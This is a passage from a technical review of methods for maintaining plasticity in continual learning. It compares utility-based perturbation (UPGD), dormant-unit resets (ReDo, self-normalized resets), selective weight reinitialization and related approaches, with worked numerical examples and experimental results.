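Averaging works badly when the score is the slope term alone. Suppose the network of the running example is at its minimum and its targets contain a little random noise. The average of $-gw$ should then be zero for every connection, but a running average keeps fluctuating, and it fluctuates most for the connections that contribute most. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, unit 3 has the lowest score 44% of the time, unit 1 23%, and unit 2, the most valuable unit, 33%. Unit 2 would therefore be chosen for replacement a third of the time, and reducing the noise would not change these percentages. Adding the saliency to the score solves this problem as long as the noise is small. With targets off by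 0.1 and an average that keeps 99% of its old value at each example, the fluctuations are typically below 0.01, much less than the gaps between the three saliencies.

Saliency estimates are also noisy for units that are rarely active. With the same running average, the unit that outputs 10 on 1% of examples would score below unit 3 about a fifth of the time, although deleting it does almost three times as much damage as deleting unit 3. A slower average would make the ranking more stable, but it would also give more weight to the unit's activity on earlier tasks.

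The slope term and the saliency both contain the outgoing weight as a factor, so new units, whose outgoing weights start at zero, would score zero and still need a maturity threshold or some other protection from replacement. Elsayed gave each new unit the median score of the existing units, then updated it with the running average.

### Present cost and future usefulness

A zero score for a new unit is correct, because deleting the unit would change nothing. But the score measures only what the unit does now.

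Suppose the task changes and does not need unit 3 for a while, and gradient descent reduces the unit's outgoing weight to zero. Deleting the unit would then leave the loss unchanged. If the old task returns, the network can recover the lost 0.18 by adjusting that one weight, because the unit's incoming weights still compute the right quantity. A replacement with random incoming weights would first have to learn to compute it. The change in loss from deletion does not distinguish this unit from one that has never learned anything.

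In *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent*, Elsayed and Mahmood (2023) define the ideal score as the average increase in loss from deletion, taken over all future time steps. They estimate it by averaging over past steps, in the hope that the future will resemble the past. This is reasonable when old tasks return but misleading just after a switch to a new task.

The slope and curvature give some information about how much deleting a unit would raise the loss after further learning. If the loss is quadratic, moving a weight to its best value lowers the loss by $g^2/2h$, where $g$ is the slope and $h$ is the curvature. For unit 3, when its weight should be 6, this reduction is 0.18. Deleting the unit now would raise the loss by 0.54, so deleting it after the network has adapted would raise the loss by 0.72, the sum of the two. However, this calculation covers only the current task, and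 none of the replacement scores discussed so far includes it.

Unlike pruning scores, two measures of a network's ability to learn describe the whole network. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) uses the expected relative improvement in the loss after a given number of gradient steps on a new task. Elsayed and Mahmood measure the share of the loss on an example that a single update removes. Ranking units with either measure would require replacing each unit in turn and training the resulting network, which would take far more computation than directly measuring how much the loss rises when each unit is deleted.

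### Perturbing weights instead of replacing units

Elsayed and Mahmood (2024) use the corrected score in a training method called Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent (UPGD). The method scores individual weights and never removes any. All weights receive gradient updates and random noise, but the more useful a weight is, the less it changes. This is meant to protect what the network has learned while keeping the rest of it able to change.

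The method's first-order utility is the slope term $-gw$, and its second-order utility adds the saliency, as in the table above. Elsayed and Mahmood compute the second derivatives with the backward rule from *HesScale* (2022), which takes little compute and is closely related to the rule Le Cun devised. *HesScale* had already suggested using its second derivatives to measure the utility of connections.

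Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the slope of every weight and, for the second-order utility, its curvature.
2. Update a running average of every weight's utility, corrected for having started at zero.
3. Divide each average by the largest one in the network, and apply the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Call the result $\bar U$.
4. Change each weight by

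$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,(g+\xi)\,(1-\bar U),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise with mean zero.

Elsayed and Mahmood explain that a weight with $\bar U=1$ does not move. With the sigmoid, no weight reaches $\bar U=1$, because the largest utility is 1 after the division and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73. The table applies the formula to the original running example with the second-order utility, plus a connection whose weight is zero.

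| Connection | Utility | Divided by the largest | $\bar U$ | Share of the update applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 44% |
| new | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

The most useful weight moves a little more than half as fast as a weight with zero utility. Only weights with negative utility, which the network would do better without, get more than half of the full update. Elsayed and Mahmood also describe a local version, which divides each weight's utility by a measure of the size of the utilities within a unit's connections or within a layer, instead of by the maximum over the whole network.

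This gradual approach needs no replacement rate or maturity threshold, because a misjudged weight only gets a slightly wrong update. A weight with zero gradient still receives noise, so a dormant ReLU unit can drift back into use. But this drift is slow, whereas reinitialization gives a unit new incoming weights in one step. With the best settings for one of the test problems, and ignoring gradients and weight decay, the noise typically moves a useless weight by about 0.035 over a task of 5,000 examples.

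In a variant called non-protecting UPGD, the factor $1-\bar U$ multiplies only the noise. Useful weights then get the full gradient update, so the method can maintain plasticity but does not prevent forgetting.

### From weights to units

Elsayed and Mahmood show that utilities can pass backwards through the network, which Dohare and colleagues had asked for. For example, if two incoming connections contribute 3 and 1 to the total of 4 in an active ReLU unit without a bias, they receive three-quarters and one-quarter of the first-order utility of the unit's outgoing connections, in proportion to their contributions.

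For the curvature part, the rule squares these shares. If the unit has one outgoing weight of 1 to a linear output and the network fits its target, the outgoing saliency is $\tfrac12\cdot4^2=8$. The incoming connections get nine-sixteenths and one-sixteenth of that, or 4.5 and 0.5. These are the correct increases in loss from deleting each connection, but they add up to 5, not 8. Elsayed and Mahmood derive an equality between a unit's incoming and outgoing sums, but their proof omits the interactions between the incoming weights, so the equality generally fails for the curvature part when several inputs are active. A program that scores units with curvature should add up the saliencies of the outgoing connections.

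A unit-level version of UPGD scores each unit by the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to a gate like Mozer and Smolensky's. It then scales the updates to all of the unit's weights by the same factor.

Classifiers pose a problem for these unit scores, as an example from Elsayed's thesis shows. Two hidden units, A and B, both output 1 and contribute to the totals for two classes, which a softmax turns into probabilities. A has outgoing weights of 3 and 1, and B has 4 and 5. The totals are therefore 7 and 6, which gives the first class, the correct one, a probability of 73%. Removing A lowers this to 27%, while removing B raises it to 88%. A is the unit to keep, but ranking the units by the total size of their outgoing weights puts B first, with 9 to A's 4.

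The table adds the derivative-based scores for the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

| Score | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of outgoing weights | 4 | 9 |
| Slope term | 0.54 | −0.27 |
| Slope term plus diagonal curvature | 1.52 | 3.76 |
| Slope term plus full curvature | 0.93 | −0.17 |
| Deletion cost | 1.00 | −0.19 |

The slope term ranks the units correctly. Adding the diagonal curvature that UPGD uses reverses the order, which makes the ranking as misleading as one based on weight size. Unit B adds a large amount to both totals, and most of this cancels in the softmax, but the diagonal rule leaves out the cancellation. Including the interaction between the two classes corrects this and brings both estimates close to the actual change in loss from deleting each unit. Applying Optimal Brain Damage directly to the last hidden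 layer of a classifier could therefore lead to worse choices than using a score without second derivatives.

Elsayed's own remedy needs no derivatives. It subtracts the average of a unit's outgoing weights from each of them before adding up their sizes, which gives 2 for A and 1 for B. Elsayed tested this score on a two-class problem with 128 hidden tanh units. When the outgoing weights started at random values, replacing units by this score improved learning, but replacing them by weight size did no better than replacing none. Replacement by weight size kept choosing the same few positions because gradient descent barely changes a unit's average outgoing weight under softmax. The original units kept their initial averages, which inflated their weight-size scores, while every replacement's average started at zero.

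In a second test, a program learned to swing up a two-link pendulum. Replacing the hidden units chosen by the new score helped slightly, while choosing them by weight size or at random made learning worse than replacing none. Neither task changed over time, so the experiments do not measure loss of plasticity, but they do show that replacement can hurt learning when the score is poor.

### How well UPGD works

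Elsayed and Mahmood compared utility estimates with the exact change in loss from deletion, and the second-order utility did best. Their network had five inputs, one layer of 50 hidden units and one output. The result supports adding curvature to the slope. But because the backward rule for curvature is exact in such a network, the test could not have revealed the errors that arise from interactions between units in deeper networks or between the outputs of a classifier.

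The main experiments use only the first-order utility, to make the comparison fair to rival methods that use only first derivatives. In each of four classification problems, the learner receives one million examples, one at a time, with no signal when the task changes.

Input-Permuted MNIST works like Online Permuted MNIST, but rearranges the pixels every 5,000 examples, which makes 200 tasks. Old features are of little use after each change, so the problem mainly tests plasticity. UPGD with weight decay maintained its accuracy, as did Shrink and Perturb. Methods designed only to prevent forgetting got steadily worse.

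The other three problems keep the images and shuffle the labels every 2,500 examples, which makes 400 tasks. A network that preserved its features would only have to relearn its last layer. On small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), learners without protection against forgetting, such as Adam with weight decay, reached a little over 40% accuracy at most, while UPGD kept improving. It did the same on handwritten characters in 47 classes and on photographs in 100 classes, where Shrink and Perturb at best held steady at a lower level. A streaming version of elastic weight consolidation also did well on these problems. It scores weights by their average squared slopes and pulls the important ones back towards their recent values.

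Elsayed and Mahmood also removed and added the parts of the method one by one. On the label problems, performance improved with the scores but only held steady without them. Noise contributed little, and the best setting for CIFAR-10 used none. On Input-Permuted MNIST, weight decay and noise together were enough to maintain accuracy, and adding the scores improved it only slightly. The scores thus seem to help mainly by protecting useful weights, whereas replacement uses a score to find useless units.

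Adding the scores alone to plain gradient descent prevented the decline in plasticity on Input-Permuted MNIST. Part of this effect may have come from smaller steps. In a network with some 280,000 weights, most utilities are probably tiny compared with the largest, so the method roughly halves most updates. The step-size search tried only values a factor of ten apart, and the comparison did not include a version that halved every update regardless of the scores.

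In reinforcement learning, Elsayed and Mahmood combined UPGD with Adam's way of setting step sizes and used the result to train simulated robots with PPO. Across 40 runs per task, performance kept improving with this combination but eventually dropped with ordinary Adam. None of these experiments includes continual backpropagation, so they don't show whether small perturbations work better than replacing whole units.

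The second-order utility was tested only on two small regression problems. The target is the average of two of 16 inputs, or its negative, and every 200 steps either the choice of inputs or the sign changes. On both problems, the second-order utility gave lower errors than the first-order utility. This result is the most direct evidence that curvature helps during continual learning. The conditions were favourable because the networks were linear and the error was squared, which made the loss exactly quadratic in each individual weight. Elsayed and Mahmood leave interactions between weights to future work.

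### Later work

No published experiment appears to use a second-order score to decide which hidden units to reinitialize. The unit-level versions of UPGD come close, but Elsayed and Mahmood ran them with first-order utilities, and the method perturbs units without replacing them. Selective weight reinitialization replaces single weights rather than whole units.

Most users of continual backpropagation have kept its original kind of score. *Class-Incremental Learning for Honey Botanical Origin Classification with Hyperspectral Images* (2025) uses the algorithm to identify the plants that honey comes from. It varies the replacement rate and the maturity threshold, but not the score. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) gives low scores to units whose outputs vary little or have little influence on the units that receive them, and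 uses bias transfer.

*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes judging units by their gradients. A gradient indicates how strongly training is still changing a unit, so it is closer to a measure of plasticity than of how much deleting the unit would raise the loss. A unit can have a zero gradient even when deleting it would raise the loss, as is true of all three units in the original running example.

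## Experiments on replacing weights, low-contribution units and inactive units

In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,000 tasks in a row and compared scores for choosing which single weights, rather than whole units, to reset. The network kept its ability to learn when they reset the weights with the lowest gradient scores, but largely lost it when they reset the smallest weights.

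The evidence is less clear for whole units because the competing methods differ in more than their scores. The main alternatives to contribution utility reset a unit once it has become inactive, without estimating how much it contributes.

### ReDo

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons". Its score divides a unit's average absolute output by the average for the layer:

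$$s_i=\frac{\overline{|h_i|}}{\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\overline{|h_k|}},$$

where $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A score of 1 means average activity. (The paper says that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but with this formula they average 1.) At fixed intervals, the program finds every unit whose score is at or below a threshold, draws new incoming weights for it, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. A threshold of 0.1 worked better than 0.025 or 0.

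Continual backpropagation replaces units at a fixed rate, even if all of them are useful. ReDo may replace none at one check and many at the next. ReDo also needs no maturity threshold, because its score ignores outgoing weights and so a new unit counts as healthy as soon as it is active.

Sokar and colleagues studied DQN, a program that learns to play Atari games by predicting the future reward from each action. Its training targets keep changing because they depend on its own predictions. The number of dormant units rose steadily during training. In an image classifier, the number also rose when they kept shuffling the labels, with a jump at each shuffle, but it fell when the labels stayed fixed. When DQN learned from a fixed set of recorded games, the number still rose, unless they replaced the changing targets with fixed random ones. Sokar and colleagues concluded that changing targets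 matter more than changing inputs. This may not hold outside reinforcement learning, since up to a quarter of the units became dormant in Online Permuted MNIST, which rearranges only the inputs.

Most dormant units stayed dormant, and deleting them during training did not affect DQN's performance. Deleting such units therefore barely increases the loss, at least on current data.

ReDo helped most when DQN made many updates per step of the game. Extra updates improved performance with ReDo, but performance collapsed without it as the number of updates grew. Across 17 games, with one update per step, ReDo also did better than both weight decay and periodically resetting whole layers.

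### A separate limit for each unit

A long run of zero outputs suggests that something is wrong with a unit that is usually active, but it is normal for one that responds only to rare inputs. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) therefore gives each unit its own limit on how long it can stay inactive. The method counts the examples since the unit's output was last nonzero and resets the unit when a run of zeros that long would be very unusual for it.

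Suppose a unit normally fires on a share $p$ of examples, independently from one example to the next. The chance that it stays silent for $a$ examples in a row is

$$(1-p)^a,$$

and the program resets the unit when this chance falls to a threshold $\eta$. It estimates $p$ from the average gap between recent firings.

With $\eta=0.001$, a unit that fires on half of all examples reaches its limit after 10 examples without firing, and a unit that fires on 1% reaches it after 688. Healthy units would also reach their limits by chance, about once every 2,000 examples for the first unit and once every 100,000 for the second, so the method mistakenly resets units that fire often far more frequently than units that fire rarely.

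Farias and Jozefiak accept this because they assume that failing to notice a dead unit does more harm if the unit used to fire often. They prove that their method is optimal if the penalty for delay is proportional to the unit's normal firing rate, and that using a single limit for all units can then produce many times as many errors. But the proof compares their method with a simplified alternative that resets only completely silent units, whereas ReDo compares average outputs.

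They also prove that resets can succeed where gradient descent fails. A single ReLU unit is trained to match another, and an adversary chooses the target after seeing the learner's starting weights. Gradient descent, even with moderate weight decay, can then do worse on average than a unit that always outputs zero. Resetting the unit whenever its average output gets too small makes the average loss tend to zero. But a single unit has no others to compensate for it, and in larger networks weight decay often maintains plasticity well.

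### Units that the three methods treat differently

The table shows four units, each with one connection to a linear output, in a network that fits its data. The average output size in their layer is 1, so each unit's ReDo score equals its average output size.

| Unit | Outgoing weight | Deletion cost | Contribution utility | ReDo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs ±1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 1 |
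| Outputs ±0.02 | 30 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Outputs 10 on 1% of examples, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Has stopped firing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods reset the silent unit. Continual backpropagation would reset the first unit next, because its outgoing weight is tiny. ReDo with a threshold of 0.1 keeps that unit and resets the second and third, the two whose deletion does the most damage. The second is unit 3 of the running example with its output divided by ten and its outgoing weight multiplied by ten. This rescaling changes its ReDo score but not its contribution utility or the damage from deleting it. Self-normalized resets would keep the first three units as long as they fire at their usual rates.

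Whether to replace the active unit whose outgoing weight is tiny depends on the purpose of replacement. Deleting it does almost no harm, so a pruning method would remove it. But unlike a dormant unit, it can still learn. Because it is active, its outgoing weight has a normal gradient and can grow as soon as the unit becomes useful. Continual backpropagation starts every replacement unit in a similar state.

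Scores based on output size can give high ranks to tanh units that are stuck near +1 or −1. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) therefore changes the contribution utility for its tanh units so that units with outputs further from these extremes score higher.

### Resetting single weights

Selective weight reinitialization, the method of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, works on connections. After a fixed number of updates, it scores every weight in each layer and resets the ones with the lowest scores. They tested two versions of each step:

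| Step | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Score | weight size, $\lvert w\rvert$ | gradient score, $\lvert gw\rvert$, from one batch |
| Selection | a fixed share of the weights in each layer | all weights scoring below a fraction of the layer's average |
| New value | random, from the starting distribution | the mean of that distribution, usually zero |

The main test used permuted MNIST with 1,000 tasks. In each task, the network saw each of 60,000 images once, in batches of 30, for a total of 2,000 updates. The network had three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and was trained with plain gradient descent. Results are averages over 30 runs.

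Without resets, accuracy fell steadily. With gradient scores and random new values, it stayed level under both selection rules and in some cases matched that of a network trained with weight decay. With weight size as the score, resetting a fixed share of the weights helped slightly, but accuracy still fell, and choosing weights by threshold did not help.

The two selection methods worked best with very different settings. When the program selected a fixed share of weights by size, the best results came from resetting 80% of the weights about every four tasks, the largest share and longest interval in the search. Resetting that many is close to starting again from scratch, so the ranking makes little difference to which weights are reset. With gradient scores and a threshold, the best results came from resetting only the weights that scored below 0.00001 times the layer's average, about once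 per task.

A threshold this low mainly selects weights whose gradient is zero or almost zero on the batch, which probably explains why the gradient score worked. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on all 30 images, every weight into or out of it scores zero. Selecting weights by gradient score therefore finds dormant units without a separate check for them, while selecting by weight size misses them. Networks whose weights were chosen by gradient score and reset to random values did not accumulate dead units. The score is also zero for weights from pixels that are blank in every image of the batch, and those pixels may contain ink after the next permutation.

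The experiment did not include a comparison with randomly chosen weights, so it doesn't show how much better the gradient score is than chance. The score is also a rough estimate because it comes from a single batch of 30 images. A healthy unit that fires on 1% of examples has a 74% chance of being inactive on all 30, and then all its weights score zero.

The choice of new value also affected accuracy, which declined when the program reset weights to the mean but held steady when it used random values. This happened even though the gradient score estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, which is normally the mean. If all the weights into and out of a dormant unit and its bias become zero, their gradients are also zero and the unit can never recover. Random values prevent this, but the score doesn't estimate how much they will disturb the network.

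Zero works better as a starting value in dynamic sparse training, which trains a network with few connections by repeatedly removing some and growing others elsewhere. A new connection between two active units has a nonzero gradient even when its weight is zero, so training can start changing it immediately. Dynamic sparse training aims to find a good small network, not to preserve plasticity, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that it performs well when the inputs change periodically. They suggest a combined method that would start with a sparse network and keep moving its connections.

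### Small layers and layer normalization

Replacing units worked as well as replacing weights in the network just described, but worse when the experimenters cut each layer to ten units or added layer normalization. For each example, layer normalization subtracts the layer's average output from each unit's output and divides the result by the layer's standard deviation.

| Units per layer | Layer normalization | Continual backpropagation | ReDo | Selective weight reinitialization |
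|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | stable | stable | stable |
| 100 | yes | lost plasticity | less accurate than weight resets | stable |
| 10 | no | fell early, then levelled off | fell early, then levelled off | stable |
| 10 | yes | much worse than with 100 units | much worse than with 100 units | stable |

Selective weight reinitialization was also at least as accurate as weight decay in three of the four networks, and it was the most accurate method in both networks with layer normalization. All three reset methods did equally well with 100 units per layer, no normalization and AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer.

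An intuitive explanation for small networks is that each replacement removes a large share of the layer, as in the earlier test with five hidden units. In the first layer, it also discards all 784 of the unit's incoming weights, including any that were still useful. Resetting single weights allows much smaller changes. The best settings for continual backpropagation are consistent with this explanation. In the search on the small network with layer normalization, the method performed best when it rarely replaced units, at a rate of about one per layer every five tasks.

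With layer normalization and 100 units, the search selected the opposite extreme, replacing about one unit per layer at every update, with a maturity threshold of one update. New units had so little protection that the algorithm may have kept replacing only the same few.

It is still unclear why layer normalization would interfere with replacing units. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that weights grew and gradients shrank under continual backpropagation in both networks with normalization. They suggest that the larger weights slowed learning, because normalization cancels the scale of the weights and so each step changes them relatively less. For ReDo in the small network, they point to shrinking gradients and less varied unit outputs. These changes occurred alongside the decline, but that does not show that they caused it.

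Normalization may be another cause, because in these networks it came after the ReLU function. Suppose four units output 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the last one is dormant. After normalization, their outputs are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The dormant unit now sends −0.82 to the units it feeds, so setting its outgoing weights to zero changes their total inputs. If its replacement outputs 4, the first unit's normalized output falls to 0.63 and the second's to −0.63, even though the new unit's outgoing weights are zero. Replacing a dormant unit can therefore do immediate damage. But resetting every weight of a dormant unit individually should have much the same effect, so this cannot fully explain why weight resets worked better.

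### A vision transformer

The same researchers then trained a vision transformer with 14 million parameters, which divides an image into patches and uses attention layers to combine information between them. It learned the same growing set of CIFAR-100 classes as Dohare and colleagues' network, in 20 tasks of 100 passes each. The results come from 20 runs.

One problem was unrelated to unit scores: the adjustable scaling factor in a transformer's layer normalization shrank during training, which made the gradients very small. With all 100 classes, the network was almost ten percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch. Rewriting the factor as $1+\gamma$, so that the penalty on large weights pulls it towards 1 instead of 0, reduced the gap to four points. None of the reset methods narrowed the gap without this correction.

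With the correction, all three reset methods performed similarly on the first 19 tasks. On the last task, three of the 20 ReDo runs, two of the continual backpropagation runs and one run without resets failed. Selective weight reinitialization had no failed runs and reduced the loss of plasticity, but it still performed worse at the end than the network trained from scratch.

This result supports weight resets less than it may seem to. The failures occurred because some weights became too small for 32-bit numbers, and more precise arithmetic would have prevented these failures. Selective weight reinitialization also reached every parameter, including those in the attention layers, where weights shrank most, while the methods that replace units applied only to the fully connected layers. At its best setting, continual backpropagation replaced only about 80 of the 1,536 hidden units in each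 block over the whole run, so it could have had little effect, good or bad.

### Comparisons between unit resets

Farias and Jozefiak compared the three ways of choosing units on four problems. One was a version of permuted MNIST and another was a version of Continual ImageNet. In the other two, the network had to memorize new random labels for the same images in each task. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, over the last tenth of the tasks, from five runs each.

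| Problem | Optimizer | No resets | Continual backpropagation | ReDo | Self-normalized resets | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | gradient descent | 71 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 82 |
| | Adam | 64 | 88 | 85 | 88 | 88 |
| Random labels, MNIST | gradient descent | 11 | 95 | 72 | 97 | 80 |
| | Adam | 11 | 95 | 67 | 98 | 95 |
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 | gradient descent | 18 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 95 |
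| | Adam | 15 | 33 | 74 | 98 | 97 |
| Continual ImageNet | gradient descent | 78 | 84 | 87 | 89 | 83 |
| | Adam | 58 | 82 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

Self-normalized resets had the highest accuracy in every row, sometimes in a tie. Continual backpropagation beat ReDo in five rows and lost in three. Continual backpropagation's poor result on CIFAR-10 with Adam shows how much the ranking of methods can depend on the optimizer. Weight decay, which doesn't score units, was often close to the best method.

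Farias and Jozefiak also describe their method as less sensitive to its settings. Its accuracy usually fell by at most two points across the thresholds that worked best on different problems, whereas making continual backpropagation's setting ten times stronger than its best value could lower accuracy by more than 72 points. But a tenfold change is a harsher test than moving between values that each worked best on some problem.

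Self-normalized resets did not help transformers when used alone. In one test, a small language model learned 500 tasks in sequence, each using the text of Shakespeare's *The Tempest* with a new random permutation of the vocabulary. Its loss over the last 50 tasks was 3.01 without resets, 3.02 with self-normalized resets, 2.81 with ReDo, 2.94 with continual backpropagation, and 0.31 with weight decay alone. Attention layers contain no hidden units of the kind these methods reset, and the attention weights kept growing. Applying weight decay only to the attention weights reduced the loss to 0.109, and adding self-normalized resets reduced it further to 0.091.

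Unit resets may therefore be useful in transformers as a supplement to weight decay. In a version of the experiment with 16 times as many weights, a third of the hidden units were inactive under weight decay, and adding resets left almost none inactive. The average loss over the last 50 tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.33, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only four runs and their results varied considerably.

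On a vision transformer trained on Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation reached 70% training accuracy, compared with 66% for self-normalized resets and 64% for ReDo. Weight decay reached 81%, and a variant that pulls weights towards their starting values instead of zero reached 92%. Self-normalized resets combined with weight decay on the attention layers did best, at 93%.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) found that ordinary training on a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes gradually made hidden units inactive, while continual backpropagation kept them active and maintained high accuracy. In continual reinforcement learning, *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found that continual backpropagation, ReDo and a related method called ReGraMa could destabilize training and make the learned behaviour collapse. All three methods reset a unit completely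 or not at all, and the paper proposes partial resets as a remedy.

Limiting resets to dormant units may also be too cautious. *DrM* (2023) describes a reinforcement learning method that also resets active units, and the method clearly outperformed ReDo in three simulated robot tasks. The paper speculates that the extra resets encourage exploration. But the method also uses the share of dormant units to set how much it explores, which could explain some of the gain. A second comparison used ReDo's resets and kept the rest of the method the same, and performance was worse.

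### Resetting weights before fine-tuning

In *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026), Coetzer, Schreuder and Bosman reset weights only once, before adapting a trained image classifier to a new task. They selected the smallest 5%, 10% or 25% of the weights and replaced them with the average of the trained weights, that average plus a little noise, or random numbers with one of two larger spreads. They tested these 12 variants on three networks and three datasets, with ten runs per experiment.

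The best variant changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +2.4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The larger random values consistently made results worse. Some networks also trained faster, including one that learned to recognize textures in 129 passes through the data instead of 218.

This is compatible with the finding that choosing by weight size failed on permuted MNIST, because fine-tuning adapts a network to one new task, not 1,000 in a row. Moving the smallest weights to the average, which is usually near zero, also changes them very little, so the successful variants resemble pruning by size more than resetting weights to random values.

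The evidence for a real gain is also weak. Coetzer and colleagues tested only the best of the 12 variants against ordinary fine-tuning, which makes a chance improvement more likely to look significant. Some of the significance tests are hard to reconcile with the averages. For the vision transformer, a gain of 0.16 points counts as significant, while a gain of 0.80 points with less variation between runs does not. The study also did not test resetting randomly chosen weights, so any benefit may not depend on choosing the smallest ones.

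### Resets without a unit score

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, avoid ranking units altogether. Whenever new data arrive, their method adjusts each weight matrix $W$ by finding the closest matrix $\widetilde W$ that satisfies

$$\widetilde W^{T}\widetilde W=I .$$

The condition makes the columns of the matrix perpendicular to each other and equal in length, much as in a well-chosen random initialization. Staying close to $W$ is meant to preserve what the network has learned. For example, if two units have incoming weights $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, the method changes them to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Each unit still responds to the same input, but neither dominates the layer. The method uses a short approximate calculation that adds less than 1% to training time.

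This also evens out the ReDo scores in a layer. For ReLU units with independent, normally distributed inputs, Han and colleagues prove that the scores move closer together as $W$ approaches the condition, and all equal 1 when it holds. Dormant units can therefore become active again without a program that identifies them.

In Han and colleagues' image experiments, continual backpropagation, ReDo and self-normalized resets all performed poorly, while FIRE was usually the best method or close to it. Han and colleagues suggest that preserving a network's ability to fit its training data does not necessarily help it on new images. Farias and Jozefiak mostly measured accuracy on training data, but they report that their method, self-normalized resets, still outperformed its rivals on new images. FIRE must be told when new data arrive, and its experiments gave the network continued access to past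 data, whereas continual backpropagation can run without either.

*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) resets entire networks in reinforcement learning. A full reset normally causes a sharp drop in performance, so AltNet trains two networks at once. One controls the robot while the other learns from the recorded experience. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the network in control and switches control to the other. Over four simulated control tasks, average scores were about 38% higher than with the standard learning algorithm and 12% higher than with ordinary full resets, without the drops. Two smaller networks with the same total number of parameters as one ordinary network gave nearly the same result. The method needs no score for choosing units because a trained network is always available to take over, but it requires training two networks.

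### Replacement and forgetting

Most of these experiments could not have revealed forgetting, because Permuted MNIST never returns to an old permutation and the CIFAR-100 experiments keep the old images in the training set. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think resets probably make forgetting worse by erasing whatever the current task does not need, but they did not test this.

*A Simple Baseline for Stable and Plastic Neural Networks* (2025) measured how well networks learned new tasks and remembered old ones. Networks trained with continual backpropagation learned new tasks about as well as networks trained separately on each one. They remembered roughly the last ten tasks but forgot earlier ones catastrophically. The paper suggests that a high maturity threshold protected the recent knowledge. Ordinary gradient descent also causes forgetting, so the result does not show how much replacing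 units added to it. The paper's own method, which uses no resets, learned new tasks equally well.

A unit that recognizes something from an old task may stop firing when the task changes, and both ReDo and self-normalized resets would then treat it as dead. With the threshold used above, a unit that normally fires on 1% of examples is reset after 688 examples without firing, far fewer than the 10,000 images in one of Farias and Jozefiak's permuted MNIST tasks. The unit's contribution utility would also fall to zero. A score computed partly from stored examples of earlier tasks could protect such a unit. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest combining a score of this kind with continued training on old examples, but leave that to future work.
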